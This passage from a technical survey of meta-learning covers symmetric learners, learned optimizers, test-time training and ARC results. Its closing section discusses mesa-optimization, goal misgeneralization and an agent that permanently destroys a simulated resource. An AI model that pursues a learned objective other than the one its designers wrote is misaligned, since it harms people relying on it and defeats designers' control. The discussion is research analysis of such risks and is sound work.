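where $x_a$ is the input's activity and $\delta_b$ is the error signal at the output. The formula is the same for every weight, and $a$ and $b$ are only labels.

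Suppose a network learns to balance a pole from two inputs, the pole's angle and its speed, and we swap the inputs. The weights on the first input now receive the changes that the weights on the second would have received, and vice versa. If all the initial weights were drawn independently from the same distribution, the network learns equally well on average after the swap. The same holds for swapped outputs, as long as the loss treats every output alike.

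Each input to RL² has its own frozen weights, so training can build in assumptions such as the first input always being the angle. Kirsch and colleagues give the example of two slot machines where the first pays much more in every training task. RL² learns to play the first machine from the start, whatever rewards it receives. This is the best policy for the training tasks, but it fails if the second machine is the better one. A randomly initialised network trained by backpropagation on a symmetric loss has no systematic preference for either machine until it receives rewards.

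This argument applies only partly to MAML. MAML's update formula is symmetric, but its starting weights are learned and not interchangeable, so it can also start out biased toward the first machine. Its remaining advantage is that further gradient steps can correct this bias.

To test the idea, Kirsch and colleagues built SymLA, a black-box learner with the same symmetry. It extends VSML, the network of many small LSTMs that did best in the scrambled-digit experiments. SymLA replaces every weight $w_{ab}$ in a layer with a small LSTM. The LSTMs all share one set of weights, but each has its own hidden state. They pass messages forwards and backwards through the layer, much as a network trained with backpropagation passes activations forwards and error signals backwards. SymLA learns a new task by changing only the hidden states, without computing gradients.

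SymLA and RL² performed about equally well on pole balancing and two other standard control problems. Shuffling the observations and actions made RL² fail but didn't change SymLA's performance. In another test, an agent in a grid could collect a heart worth +1 or a trap worth −1, and then the two rewards were swapped. RL² kept collecting hearts and lost reward, while SymLA learned to collect traps. SymLA can also handle a different number of actions. After training on problems with 8 slot machines, it did as well on problems with 12 as a version trained on 12.

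This flexibility made learning slower on familiar tasks. With the original rewards, RL² went straight to the hearts, whereas SymLA started with rewards near zero and had to learn which object was good. The earlier example of estimating a mean showed the same trade-off.

SymLA passes the shuffling tests by construction, so they confirm that the design works but not that it extrapolates more generally. In a harder test, SymLA trained only on grid worlds and then faced the pole-balancing problem, where it improved with experience and RL² did not. The grid's inputs were all zeros and ones while the pole's varied continuously, so the observations were mixed at random for each agent during grid training.

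SymLA also has far more memory than an ordinary LSTM with the same number of trained weights, because every connection has its own hidden state. In the scrambled-digit experiments, memory had a large effect on how well black-box learners generalised. Even so, weight updates and gradients are not necessary for this kind of extrapolation, since SymLA uses neither.

### Learned optimizers from VeLO to 2026

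VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) is the largest attempt to learn an optimizer. A tiny network with two hidden layers of four units computes the change to each weight. An LSTM for each weight matrix generates the tiny network's weights from statistics of the gradients, the training loss and the fraction of training completed. The outer loop trained many kinds of network and used about 4,000 months of TPU computation.

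Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam, a standard hand-written optimizer that scales each weight's step using running averages of its gradients. On 83 small test problems, VeLO without any tuning was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate every time, and more than four times faster on about half. But it failed in several ways outside its training range:

- It fell behind hand-written optimizers on models with more than about 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned baseline.
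- Its training runs had at most 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the properties of materials, it did very well in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 or more its results got worse in absolute terms.
- When it took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. Its own training had always started from random weights.
- It had never trained on reinforcement learning. With one algorithm it trained a simulated ant to walk, though less well than Adam did, and with another the ant only learned to stand still.

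VeLO learns its own step-size schedule, which appears to warm up from small steps and decay later in the run. It therefore needs to know the total number of steps in advance, as *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out, and the schedule can go wrong when a run is longer than any used in meta-training.

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, gave much of this back to the designer. Their small network outputs a matrix $U$ of proposed changes for each weight matrix $W$, and hand-written operations turn it into the update:

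$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\mathrm{orth}(U)}{\lVert \mathrm{orth}(U)\rVert_{\mathrm{rms}}} - \eta\lambda W$$

The orthogonalisation step, $\mathrm{orth}$, gives the independent directions in $U$ roughly equal strength. Dividing by the root mean square then fixes the typical size of a change, which cancels the error if the network's output is a thousand times too large on an unfamiliar model. The user chooses the step size $\eta$, its schedule and the weight decay $\lambda$, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Ordinary Adam handles parameters that don't form a matrix.

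Training Celo2 took 4.5 hours on one GPU and used only small networks that classified images of 8 by 8 pixels. Celo2 was then used to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than any network in its own training, and reached a lower loss than both VeLO and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It also stayed stable on a large image dataset for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of its training runs. VeLO ran without tuning, as its designers intended, whereas Celo2 used the best of seven learning rates on each new task.

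Moudgil and colleagues also varied the parts of a simpler version without orthogonalisation. For each variant, they tuned the learning rate and then measured the loss on a language model with 30 million weights.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Normalised updates, varied training | 3.812 |
| Network also sets a separate size for each change | 3.900 |
| No normalisation | 3.961 |
| Normalisation added only after training | 3.992 |
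| No variation of the training tasks | 4.417 |

Normalisation helped only when the network trained with it. The change in the last row had the largest effect, and it was to the training data rather than the update rule. Moudgil and colleagues varied the tasks by randomly rescaling the weights of the networks in training, which changes the size of the gradients. So a designer can protect a learned rule against unfamiliar scales by building in normalisation, training on many scales, or both.

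The benefit of the learned part of Celo2 is less clear. Muon is a hand-written optimizer that orthogonalises a running average of the gradient. Moudgil and colleagues compared it with a version of Celo2 that differed only in using the learned network's output instead of that average. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Removing a hand-set multiplier of 0.2 from Celo2 raised its loss to 3.3679, a change about 25 times as large as the gap between the two optimizers. The learned network did no harm far outside its training range, but in this comparison nearly all of Celo2's performance came from the hand-written parts around it.

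Designers can also pass on their knowledge through training. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, trained learned optimizers to imitate a hand-written one, then gradually replaced imitation with the task's own loss. They also restarted many training runs from the point where an earlier run had reached its lowest loss, so that the optimizer trained more on the later stages where it tended to fail.

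Applying this method, ELO, to a plain learned optimizer with no output normalisation raised the accuracy of a vision transformer it trained on the ImageNet photo collection from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. The optimizer's architecture stayed the same, so a lack of hand-written structure did not cause its earlier failure. Imitation accounted for much of the improvement in tests on a small language model, and restarts without imitation made training unstable.

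Applied to Celo2, ELO beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-written ones, and suggest larger-scale meta-training as a remedy. As of mid-2026, learned optimizers could match or beat well-tuned hand-written ones on some realistic tasks, but they still had trouble scaling to larger models.

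### Networks, formulas and rules proposed by a language model

The systems so far differ in what the outer loop learns, whereas Goldie and colleagues compared ways of finding the same component. They did this for several components of reinforcement-learning algorithms. They trained a neural network with an outer loop, then distilled it by training other networks of the same size or smaller to imitate it. They also searched for a short formula that imitated the original network. Separately, they asked o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI, to propose rules as computer code. It started from a hand-written rule and received a score for each proposal before making the next.

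Goldie and colleagues trained most rules on either a simulated ant or four simplified Atari games called MinAtar. They then tested the rules on ten environments, including other robots, pole balancing and a survival game called Craftax-Classic.

The simplest component was a penalty inside PPO. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, using the ratio $r$ between an action's new and old probabilities. Let $A$ be the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. When $A$ is positive, PPO's penalty is

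$$A\,\max(0,\ r-1-\varepsilon)$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so it starts once the ratio exceeds 1.2. After training on the ant, the language model's best proposal was

$$A\,\max(0,\ \log r-\varepsilon)^2$$

which also does nothing until the ratio is somewhat above 1, and then grows smoothly instead of in a straight line. The proposed penalties did clearly worse than the learned networks in the training environments, but best outside them.

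The other components were optimizers and LPG. One optimizer had 8 inputs: the weight, its gradient and six running averages. Another, OPEN, had 20 inputs, including how far training had progressed and how inactive a neuron was. The table summarises results outside the training environments.

| Component | Inputs | Language model's proposal | Distilled networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO penalty | 7 | Best | Often slightly better than the original |
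| Simple optimizer | 8 | Best by a wide margin | No clear gain |
| OPEN without memory | 20 | Failed | Same-size copy slightly better after MinAtar |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Better than the original | Poor |
| LPG | 19 | Not attempted | Better on average |

Most of the language model's successful proposals stayed close to a hand-written rule. For OPEN with memory, the winning proposal was very similar to Adam and used the extra inputs only slightly. The language model found it early, and its later attempts to use more of the inputs did much worse. For OPEN without memory, many proposals did not run. Goldie and colleagues did not try LPG because they had no suitable hand-written rule for the language model to start from.

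Formulas also failed when there were many inputs. The one that imitated OPEN after training on the ant amounts to a small constant plus random noise. It doesn't include the sign of the gradient, so it can't move a weight in the direction that reduces the loss. For both optimizers, the formula found after MinAtar training produced invalid numbers in unfamiliar environments. These results give little support to some researchers' expectation that short formulas would generalise better than networks.

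The language model's optimizers had an important advantage in the comparison because they used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, including the test environments, and the learned networks did not. The tuned rates for Adam ranged from 0.0003 to 0.007, so a single fixed rate would have suited some environments badly. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge that this tuning is a small amount of adaptation on the test tasks. The PPO penalty experiments are a fairer test, since they tuned the learning rate for each environment whichever penalty they used.

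Rules close to PPO and Adam also benefit from earlier selection by researchers, which the experiments don't measure. Researchers kept these algorithms because they worked on a wide range of problems, including several of the standard benchmarks used here. That selection acted as a much broader outer loop, and the language model started from its result. The model's success outside the four games or the ant is therefore good evidence for staying close to a well-tested rule, but weaker evidence that language models can discover new rules that extrapolate.

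Goldie and colleagues trained each rule only once, because meta-training takes a lot of compute. They tested each rule with 16 random seeds per environment, which measures how reliably a given rule trains agents but not how reliably the method finds a good rule. Some of the rankings could change if they repeated the meta-training.

### Which hand-written parts seem to matter

The evidence most clearly supports controlling the size of each step. VeLO learned its own step sizes and failed on larger models and longer runs, whereas Celo2 normalised its updates, let the user tune the step size and scaled much further. The language model's optimizers also relied on tuned step sizes. These results fit the earlier finding that a badly chosen step size can make gradient descent diverge.

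Treating all weights, inputs and outputs alike also seems to help extrapolation. Backpropagation does this automatically, and SymLA's results suggest that a learned procedure can too. In reinforcement learning, MetaGenRL needed hand-written estimates of future reward, but LPG shows that a rule can learn what to predict instead.

Learning the exact direction of each update seems safer, at least when hand-written operations control the update's size. So the evidence doesn't support a rule that extrapolation gets worse with every additional part the outer loop learns. ELO's results complicate such a rule further, because much better training fixed the poor extrapolation of an optimizer with little built-in structure.

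These conclusions come from comparing systems that differ in many ways, including their training tasks, memory and tuning. A controlled study would start with one hand-written learner and let the outer loop learn its parts one at a time: the direction of each update, its size, the schedule and the loss. Every version would need the same training tasks, memory and number of trial runs on each new task, since trying seven learning rates uses seven times as much experience as trying one. Each version would also need many meta-training runs, because the scrambled-digit experiments showed that results can depend heavily on the random seed.

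## Do gradient steps at the time of use help large transformers on unfamiliar tasks

Large language models normally learn new tasks in context. Test-time training also updates some of the model's weights at the time of use, by gradient descent on the new task's own data. Researchers can test the same pretrained model with and without these updates, which separates the effect of changing the weights from the effect of the architecture. Finn and Levine's comparison of MAML with SNAIL could not separate these effects.

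### Building a training set from a few examples

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, start with a language model, a few demonstrations of a task (inputs with their correct outputs) and a test input. Their method has five steps:

1. Hold out one demonstration and put the others in a prompt. The held-out input becomes a practice question with a known answer. Repeat this for each demonstration, and shuffle the order of the others to make more practice tasks.
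2. Make altered copies where the task allows it. In a puzzle about coloured grids, for example, the rule usually survives if every grid is rotated or flipped.
3. Add a small trainable adapter to the frozen model and take gradient steps that reduce its error on the practice tasks. The adapter, of a type called LoRA, adds a product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix.
4. Put all the original demonstrations in the prompt and predict the output for the test input.
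5. Discard the adapter, which restores the original model for the next task.

The model still learns in context in step 4, so the gradient steps supplement in-context learning. Unlike MAML's starting weights, the model's weights come from ordinary training, with no outer loop to prepare them for these updates.

### Results on ARC and BIG-Bench Hard

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on ARC, a collection of grid puzzles each designed to require a new rule. Each puzzle comes with two to seven demonstrations, and the model has two attempts to get every cell of the output right. Before test-time training, they fine-tuned their models on synthetic puzzles, many based on ARC's training set.

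On 80 validation puzzles, test-time training raised the number that a model with 1 billion weights solved from 5 to 29. (The paper prints some of these figures as percentages, but its other numbers fit only if they are counts.)

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the demonstrations within each prompt | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
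| Training on single input-output pairs, without a prompt of demonstrations | 18 |
| No altered copies | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The altered copies account for more than half of the puzzles solved, but the gradient steps helped even without them. Akyürek and colleagues used these 80 puzzles to choose their settings, which may somewhat inflate the method's results.

Taking gradient steps at the time of use raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3% to 47.1% on all 400 validation puzzles. Starting from another group's fine-tuned model raised the score to 53.0%, and adding a system that searches for programs raised it to 61.9%, about the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored 47.5% on hidden puzzles.

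The 47.1% score also relied on voting. The model solved rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle, undid the rotation or flip in each answer, and chose the most frequent answers. Voting also works with frozen weights, and it is unclear whether the 18.3% baseline used it. The weight updates may therefore not account for the whole difference.

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 language tasks, provides a cleaner comparison because Akyürek and colleagues used neither altered copies nor voting on it. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model ten demonstrations of each task and averaged the results over five randomly chosen sets.

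| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 40.9% |
| In-context learning with frozen weights | 50.5% |
| Training on single input-output pairs | 51.5% |
| Several gradient steps on one prompt | 55.7% |
| Full test-time training | 57.8% |

Training on one prompt, without shuffling the demonstrations, gained 5.2 points over in-context learning from the same ten examples. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on data augmentation. Training on single pairs barely helped, so both gradient descent and the form of the practice tasks matter.

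The full method improved 12 of the 27 tasks by at least two points and made two worse by at least that much. Some of the largest gains were on tasks with regular structure, such as matching brackets. Accuracy at evaluating Boolean expressions, which takes several steps of calculation, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. In all these tests, the model had to answer without working through the problem in text, so the results don't show how gradient steps compare with longer reasoning.

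Sharing one adapter across all tasks lowered performance on ARC but raised it on BIG-Bench Hard. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that, for many of the language tasks, training on one improves performance on others. Part of the gain could also come from adapting to the benchmark's format rather than learning each task's rule.

### When a pretrained start helps

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, calculated what one gradient step does to a single linear attention layer. Each task is a linear function of $d$ inputs with no noise. With $n$ examples in the prompt and a weight matrix $W$, the layer predicts

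$$\hat{y} = x_q^{\top} W u, \qquad u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

One gradient step on $W$ then uses another $k$ labelled examples from the same task. The step adds a matrix of the form $g u^{\top}$ to $W$, where the vector $g$ depends on the layer's errors on those examples. Later prompts from the same task produce a similar $u$, so this matrix corrects their predictions too.

The table applies their formulas to a prompt with as many examples as input dimensions, in the limit of many dimensions. The pretrained layer learned from tasks that point equally in all directions, and the other layer starts with $W = 0$. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

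| Extra examples per dimension ($k/d$) | Error from pretrained start | Error from zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 0.388 | 0.100 |
| No limit | 0.375 | 0 |

The pretrained start is better until there are about 1.33 extra examples per dimension, and worse after that. Gozeten and colleagues measure the error on fresh prompts, each with new sampling noise in every direction. The pretrained $W$ passes this noise on to the prediction, and an update of the form $g u^{\top}$ can't remove most of it.

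Taking more steps doesn't help much because the training prompt stays the same, so every step has the same $u^{\top}$ on the right. This restriction comes from the setup rather than from gradient descent itself. Akyürek and colleagues' method avoids it by changing which demonstrations are in the prompt.

For a task unlike those in pretraining, let $A$ be the error from the layer's mismatch with the task and $B$ the error from sampling noise. The error before the step is about $A + B$, and the step reduces it by about

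$$\frac{k}{k+d}\cdot\frac{A^2}{A+B}$$

The reduction grows with $A$, so test-time training helps most when pretraining fits the task badly, though the remaining error can still be large. Suppose there are 500 dimensions and 250 examples in the prompt, and the new task points in the one direction that pretraining left out. By these formulas, the error starts at 1.22, worse than always predicting zero, and one step with unlimited extra data reduces it to 0.40. The same step from zero weights brings the error close to 0. When the pretraining tasks match the new one perfectly, starting from the pretrained weights always gives a lower error than starting from zero.

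Gozeten and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture. They pretrained it on one distribution of linear tasks and adapted it to another, using between 64 and 512 examples. The pretrained network did better with few examples, but a randomly initialised one overtook it as the number grew. This suggests that an unsuitable starting point can hurt performance in a way that more data doesn't quickly fix. The experiment is a small version of the test that MAML still lacks.

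They also applied test-time training to TabPFN, the transformer for tabular data. With 200 examples in its prompt, the updated model nearly matched the original with 1,000. However, the updates used 1,000 examples, so the method shortened the prompt without reducing the amount of labelled data used.

### Training the starting point for later updates

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, brought back MAML's trained starting point in language models with up to 3 billion weights. Their inner loop treats one long text as the task. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text, and after every 1,000 or so tokens it takes a gradient step on its prediction errors. In the simplest version, with a step after every token, the outer loop chooses the starting weights $W_0$ to minimise

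$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})$$

where $\ell_t$ is the error on token $t$ and $W_{t-1}$ is the weights after learning from the earlier tokens. Ordinary pretraining minimises $\ell_t(W_0)$ instead.

The choice of starting weights mattered a great deal in a toy transformer with no attention layers, which could retain information from earlier text only by changing its weights. Gradient steps from ordinary pretrained weights barely helped, but with weights trained for these updates, the model performed almost as well as a transformer with full attention. Mandi and colleagues' results with Reptile had weakened Finn and Levine's case for training the starting weights, but this result supports it.

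The main models combine weight updates with attention to the most recent 8,000 tokens. On texts of 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-weight model had a lower prediction error than a transformer with full attention and processed the text 2.7 times faster. The architecture alone accounts for little of the benefit, since removing the updates from a smaller model raised its loss from 2.805 to 2.825, almost the same as an ordinary transformer's 2.827.

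Much of the advantage over full attention appeared in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had taken a gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only need to suit the text immediately ahead, because later updates will prepare the model for the rest. If so, test-time training helps partly by changing what the model has to learn before test time.

The method has several costs:

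- Computation: training was 3.4 times slower than for full attention at a length of 8,000 tokens, because the outer loop needs second derivatives, as MAML's does.
- Instability: steps based on single tokens could make the gradients explode, and updating the attention layers destabilised the outer loop. The final method uses larger batches and updates only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network.
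- Forgetting: gradient steps can overwrite knowledge from pretraining, so each updated block has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed.
- Poor recall: when the model had to find a specific string in 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 3% to 6% of the time, depending on the test. Full attention succeeded 64% to 99% of the time.

These experiments trained the models on long books and tested them on other books, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds weight updates to already released models. Its method raised four models' scores on a benchmark of long-context tasks by 2.9 to 4.1 points. The other methods it compared did not consistently improve all four models, so adding weight updates to a pretrained model doesn't reliably help.

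### Solving the inner problem exactly

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built the optimiser into the layers of a network. As in attention, each token produces a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The layer finds the matrix $\Phi$ that best predicts all the values so far from their keys, by least squares with a small penalty on large weights, and then outputs $\Phi q$. Leaving out the gradual discounting of older tokens, the solution is

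$$\Phi = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^{\top} + \Lambda\Big)^{-1}$$

where $\Lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second bracket supplies the correction for input size that a linear attention layer lacks. However, this protects only the linear fit from keys to values. The network's frozen weights still decide what the keys and values contain, and later layers may respond badly to an unfamiliar output.

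The layer computes the solution with conjugate gradient, which approaches the exact solution step by step. Von Oswald and colleagues normally used 30 steps per token. Stopping once the solution was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine without hurting performance. They still call the extra computation the design's biggest shortcoming.

MesaNet solves its inner optimization problem exactly, while Gated DeltaNet takes one gradient step per token. With 1 billion weights in each model, average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.79 for MesaNet and 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet. MesaNet scored 41.8% on tests of recalling information from the prompt, while an ordinary transformer scored 52.3%. The exact solution therefore gave a small advantage over Gated DeltaNet at familiar lengths but no clear advantage on texts up to 16 times longer than those in training, where the two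 models did about equally well.

Von Oswald and colleagues relate their design, MesaNet, to mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model itself searches for solutions that satisfy an objective. They wrote MesaNet's search procedure themselves, and training determines which keys and values it has to fit.

### ARC since 2024

ARC scores have risen far beyond Akyürek and colleagues' results, even on harder versions of the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each of the new puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best competition score on this version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in results released on December 4, 2026. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress, but doesn't specify whether the winning system updated its weights.

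Models can also adapt very well with frozen weights. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game and revise it. This raised the score on the public games to about 99%.

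The software around a model can make a large difference even without such a program. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a gain from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Like the table of values in RL³, a written record lets learning continue outside the weights. These models are much more capable than the ones Akyürek and colleagues used, so the newer results don't show that gradient steps would add nothing.

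Gradient descent at test time can also solve some ARC puzzles without any pretraining. CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle and scores about 20% to 34% on the original ARC, according to ARC Prize, which runs the competition. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from random weights on both the ARC training puzzles and the demonstrations from the test puzzles.

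Vakde also points out that every concept needed for the original ARC's evaluation puzzles appears in its training puzzles. A model may therefore score highly by combining familiar concepts in new ways, which is closer to filling gaps in the training range than to going beyond it.

### Gradient descent or extra computation

Test-time training gives a model more computation as well as new weights. Akyürek and colleagues' procedure took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU for 100 ARC puzzles, or roughly seven minutes per puzzle. A frozen model could use that time to vote over many more versions of the puzzle or to reason at length. Their BIG-Bench Hard results make it unlikely that data augmentation explains the whole gain, but they don't rule out that extra computation does.

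A fair comparison would use one pretrained model, with the same demonstrations, altered copies and total computation in every condition:

- Frozen weights, with the altered copies in the prompt and voting over many answers.
- Frozen weights, with long written reasoning and a record of earlier attempts.
- Gradient steps on practice tasks made from the new task's demonstrations.
- Gradient steps on practice tasks with the same format but a different rule.

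If training on the wrong rule helped as much as training on the right one, the model would mainly be learning the format. If the frozen models did equally well, extra computation would explain the gain. If training on the right rule worked better than all the other conditions, that would show that the weight updates help the model learn the task.

As in the experiments proposed earlier for small transformers and MAML, the test tasks should grow gradually less like the pretraining tasks and come with up to several thousand demonstrations, and researchers should also repeat the gradient steps starting from random weights.

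## Which kind of inner learner is easier to predict

A learner can be wrong about a strange task and still be predictable. After training on 50 example pairs, the linear attention layer described earlier gives answers 3.85 times too large when its inputs double in size, and anyone who knows its formula can calculate that error in advance. The small transformers trained on scrambled digits were much harder to predict because, for some numbers of training tasks, the random seed determined whether a run memorised the tasks or learned a general procedure.

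When a task is outside the training range, a designer needs to know what the learner will aim for and how it will respond to correction.

### Written and learned objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the base objective, which is the loss or reward that designers write, from an objective that training may produce in a network. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense. If it trains a network that also searches in this way, the network is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below") and its objective is the mesa-objective.

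Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. An agent that seeks doors then earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that seeks red things might navigate skilfully to the wrong place. Designers control the reward, but training selects a network by its outputs, so they can't directly choose the mesa-objective. Once training ends, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective.

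Learned optimizers such as VeLO are trained to optimise, whereas a mesa-optimizer can arise in training for any task where searching helps. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered research like RL² the closest that machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimizers. Whether RL² is one depends on its internal computation, which its behaviour may not reveal. On slot-machine problems, for instance, a network could play well by counting wins and losses, without searching.

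Varied training, which helped transformers to fill gaps between their training tasks, may also make mesa-optimizers more likely. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that measures search effort in bits, each of which halves the remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of task, each needing a different strategy. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on producing a network that does $x$ bits of searching by itself on every task, and divide the rest between the tasks. Each task then gets

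$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. If $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$, the best $x$ is 5 for 10 kinds of task and 50 for 100 kinds. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

Building a search procedure into a system by hand may reduce the benefit of learning another. MAML's gradient steps are such a search, with an objective that the designer writes. A learned loss such as MetaGenRL's makes the search less predictable, because training doesn't determine what a learned objective will reward outside the training range.

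### What the designer controls

The argument for explicit gradient descent is mostly about control. If the loss is wrong for a new task, the designer can replace it and run the same procedure. The designer can also check the loss after every step, change the step size and decide when to stop.

A black-box learner receives rewards or labels as inputs, and its frozen weights determine how it uses them. The designer can measure its progress by scoring its predictions on held-out examples, but if the score is poor, they can only change the inputs or the weights.

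*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose response to reward failed in this way. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. During training, an expert bot visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and collected more and more negative reward, even though its inputs included its past rewards. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

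The reward in training was correct, but following the bot always earned it, so the agent did not need to learn what to do when following failed. A MAML agent might well have followed the bot at first too. Its policy gradient update, a rule chosen by the designer, lowers the probability of actions that lead to bad outcomes, so it would then have made following less likely.

How language models respond to labels also depends on their earlier training. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave examples with reversed labels, such as "negative" for positive film reviews and vice versa, to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models learned to predict the reversed labels better than chance, but they remained less certain than with normal labels, and the gap levelled off as examples accumulated. Telling the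 models about the reversal helped at first but eventually made no difference.

The models still used new information. They learned to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, a task that could not have appeared in their training data. When the labels were the arbitrary letters A and B, they learned either assignment equally well. They had difficulty only with labels that contradicted earlier training. Kossen and colleagues also cite evidence that replacing labels can reduce accuracy during fine-tuning, so gradient descent does not avoid the problem entirely.

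The order of the examples mattered too. When half the examples used normal labels and half used reversed ones, the models favoured whichever kind came last. A gradient averaged over all the examples can't depend on their order, although order can affect the result if the learner takes a separate step for each example.

Some odd behaviour is due more to the examples than to the learner. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which the model asks for two unknown values before evaluating an expression. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" Every example included a question before the answer, so fine-tuning on the same dialogues might have taught it the same habit.

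A similar caution applies to *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), which gave six small language models eight examples that all had the same label, then tested them on an item that needed the other label. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. A classifier fine-tuned on those eight examples would probably also learn to give one answer every time. The more informative result is that, in one of the models, the correct answer was almost always readable in the middle layers before later layers replaced it. The designer of a frozen learner may need to inspect its layers in this way to find out how it uses labels.

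### What a written loss leaves open

Finn and Levine's universality theorem shows that a deep enough network can compute almost any function of its data after one gradient step, so the written loss does not necessarily describe how the network behaves after that step.

A network with a single weight $\theta$ shows how this can happen. The weight starts at 0, and the network's output is $h(\theta)$. Very close to zero, $h(\theta)=\theta$, but it then bends sharply, so that $h(\theta)=-\theta$ everywhere else. The task has one example with label 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The initial gradient is −1, so a step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to 1. The output is now −1, the opposite of the label, even though the learner took a gradient step on squared error.

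A designer who checked the loss would see it rise from 0.5 to 2. In this example, a second step moves $\theta$ to −1 and gives the correct output. So the theorem is a good reason to distrust a single unchecked step, but a weaker objection to a learner that measures its loss and keeps updating.

However, checking the loss covers only the supplied examples, and the starting weights strongly influence what the network does on other inputs. Ordinary losses and data should need much simpler networks than Finn and Levine's construction, and they see this as a helpful inductive bias. The theorem doesn't establish that outer loops tend to find those simpler networks, but if they do, the loss should be a better guide in practice than the theorem suggests.

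The starting weights also determine everything the learner does before its first update. In reinforcement learning, that includes collecting the data it learns from, which is why Xiong and colleagues' MAML agent learned nothing in sparse navigation. Researchers have used other outer loops to produce starting weights that resist later learning.

Gradient descent in the inner loop can also produce a mesa-optimizer. If a MAML agent practises in mazes where every door is red, its loss is the same whether it learns to seek doors or red things. So even though the designer writes the inner loss, the trained network may pursue a different objective.

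One clear advantage of a frozen learner is that the weights a designer tests are the weights people later use. Shah and colleagues show what can happen when the weights keep changing, using an agent that learned continuously in a small grid world and earned reward by chopping trees. Trees grew back faster when more were left, so the best policy was to stop chopping when they became scarce. As the agent improved, its reward rose to a peak, and then it cut down almost every tree. Reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees could not regrow once they were all gone, the agent wiped them out permanently.

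The reward was correct throughout, and measured progress peaked just before the collapse. Monitoring the loss therefore gives little protection against actions whose damage appears only later. Restoring the starting weights after each task limits lasting changes to the weights, but it doesn't undo damage outside the model, such as the loss of the trees.

A learner with frozen weights can use only the procedures those weights encode, but the procedures may behave differently with unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger and colleagues point out that running a model for longer than in training, or giving it more memories, in itself changes the conditions it operates under. A language model that keeps written notes can therefore behave in ways that short tests did not reveal, even though its weights stay the same.

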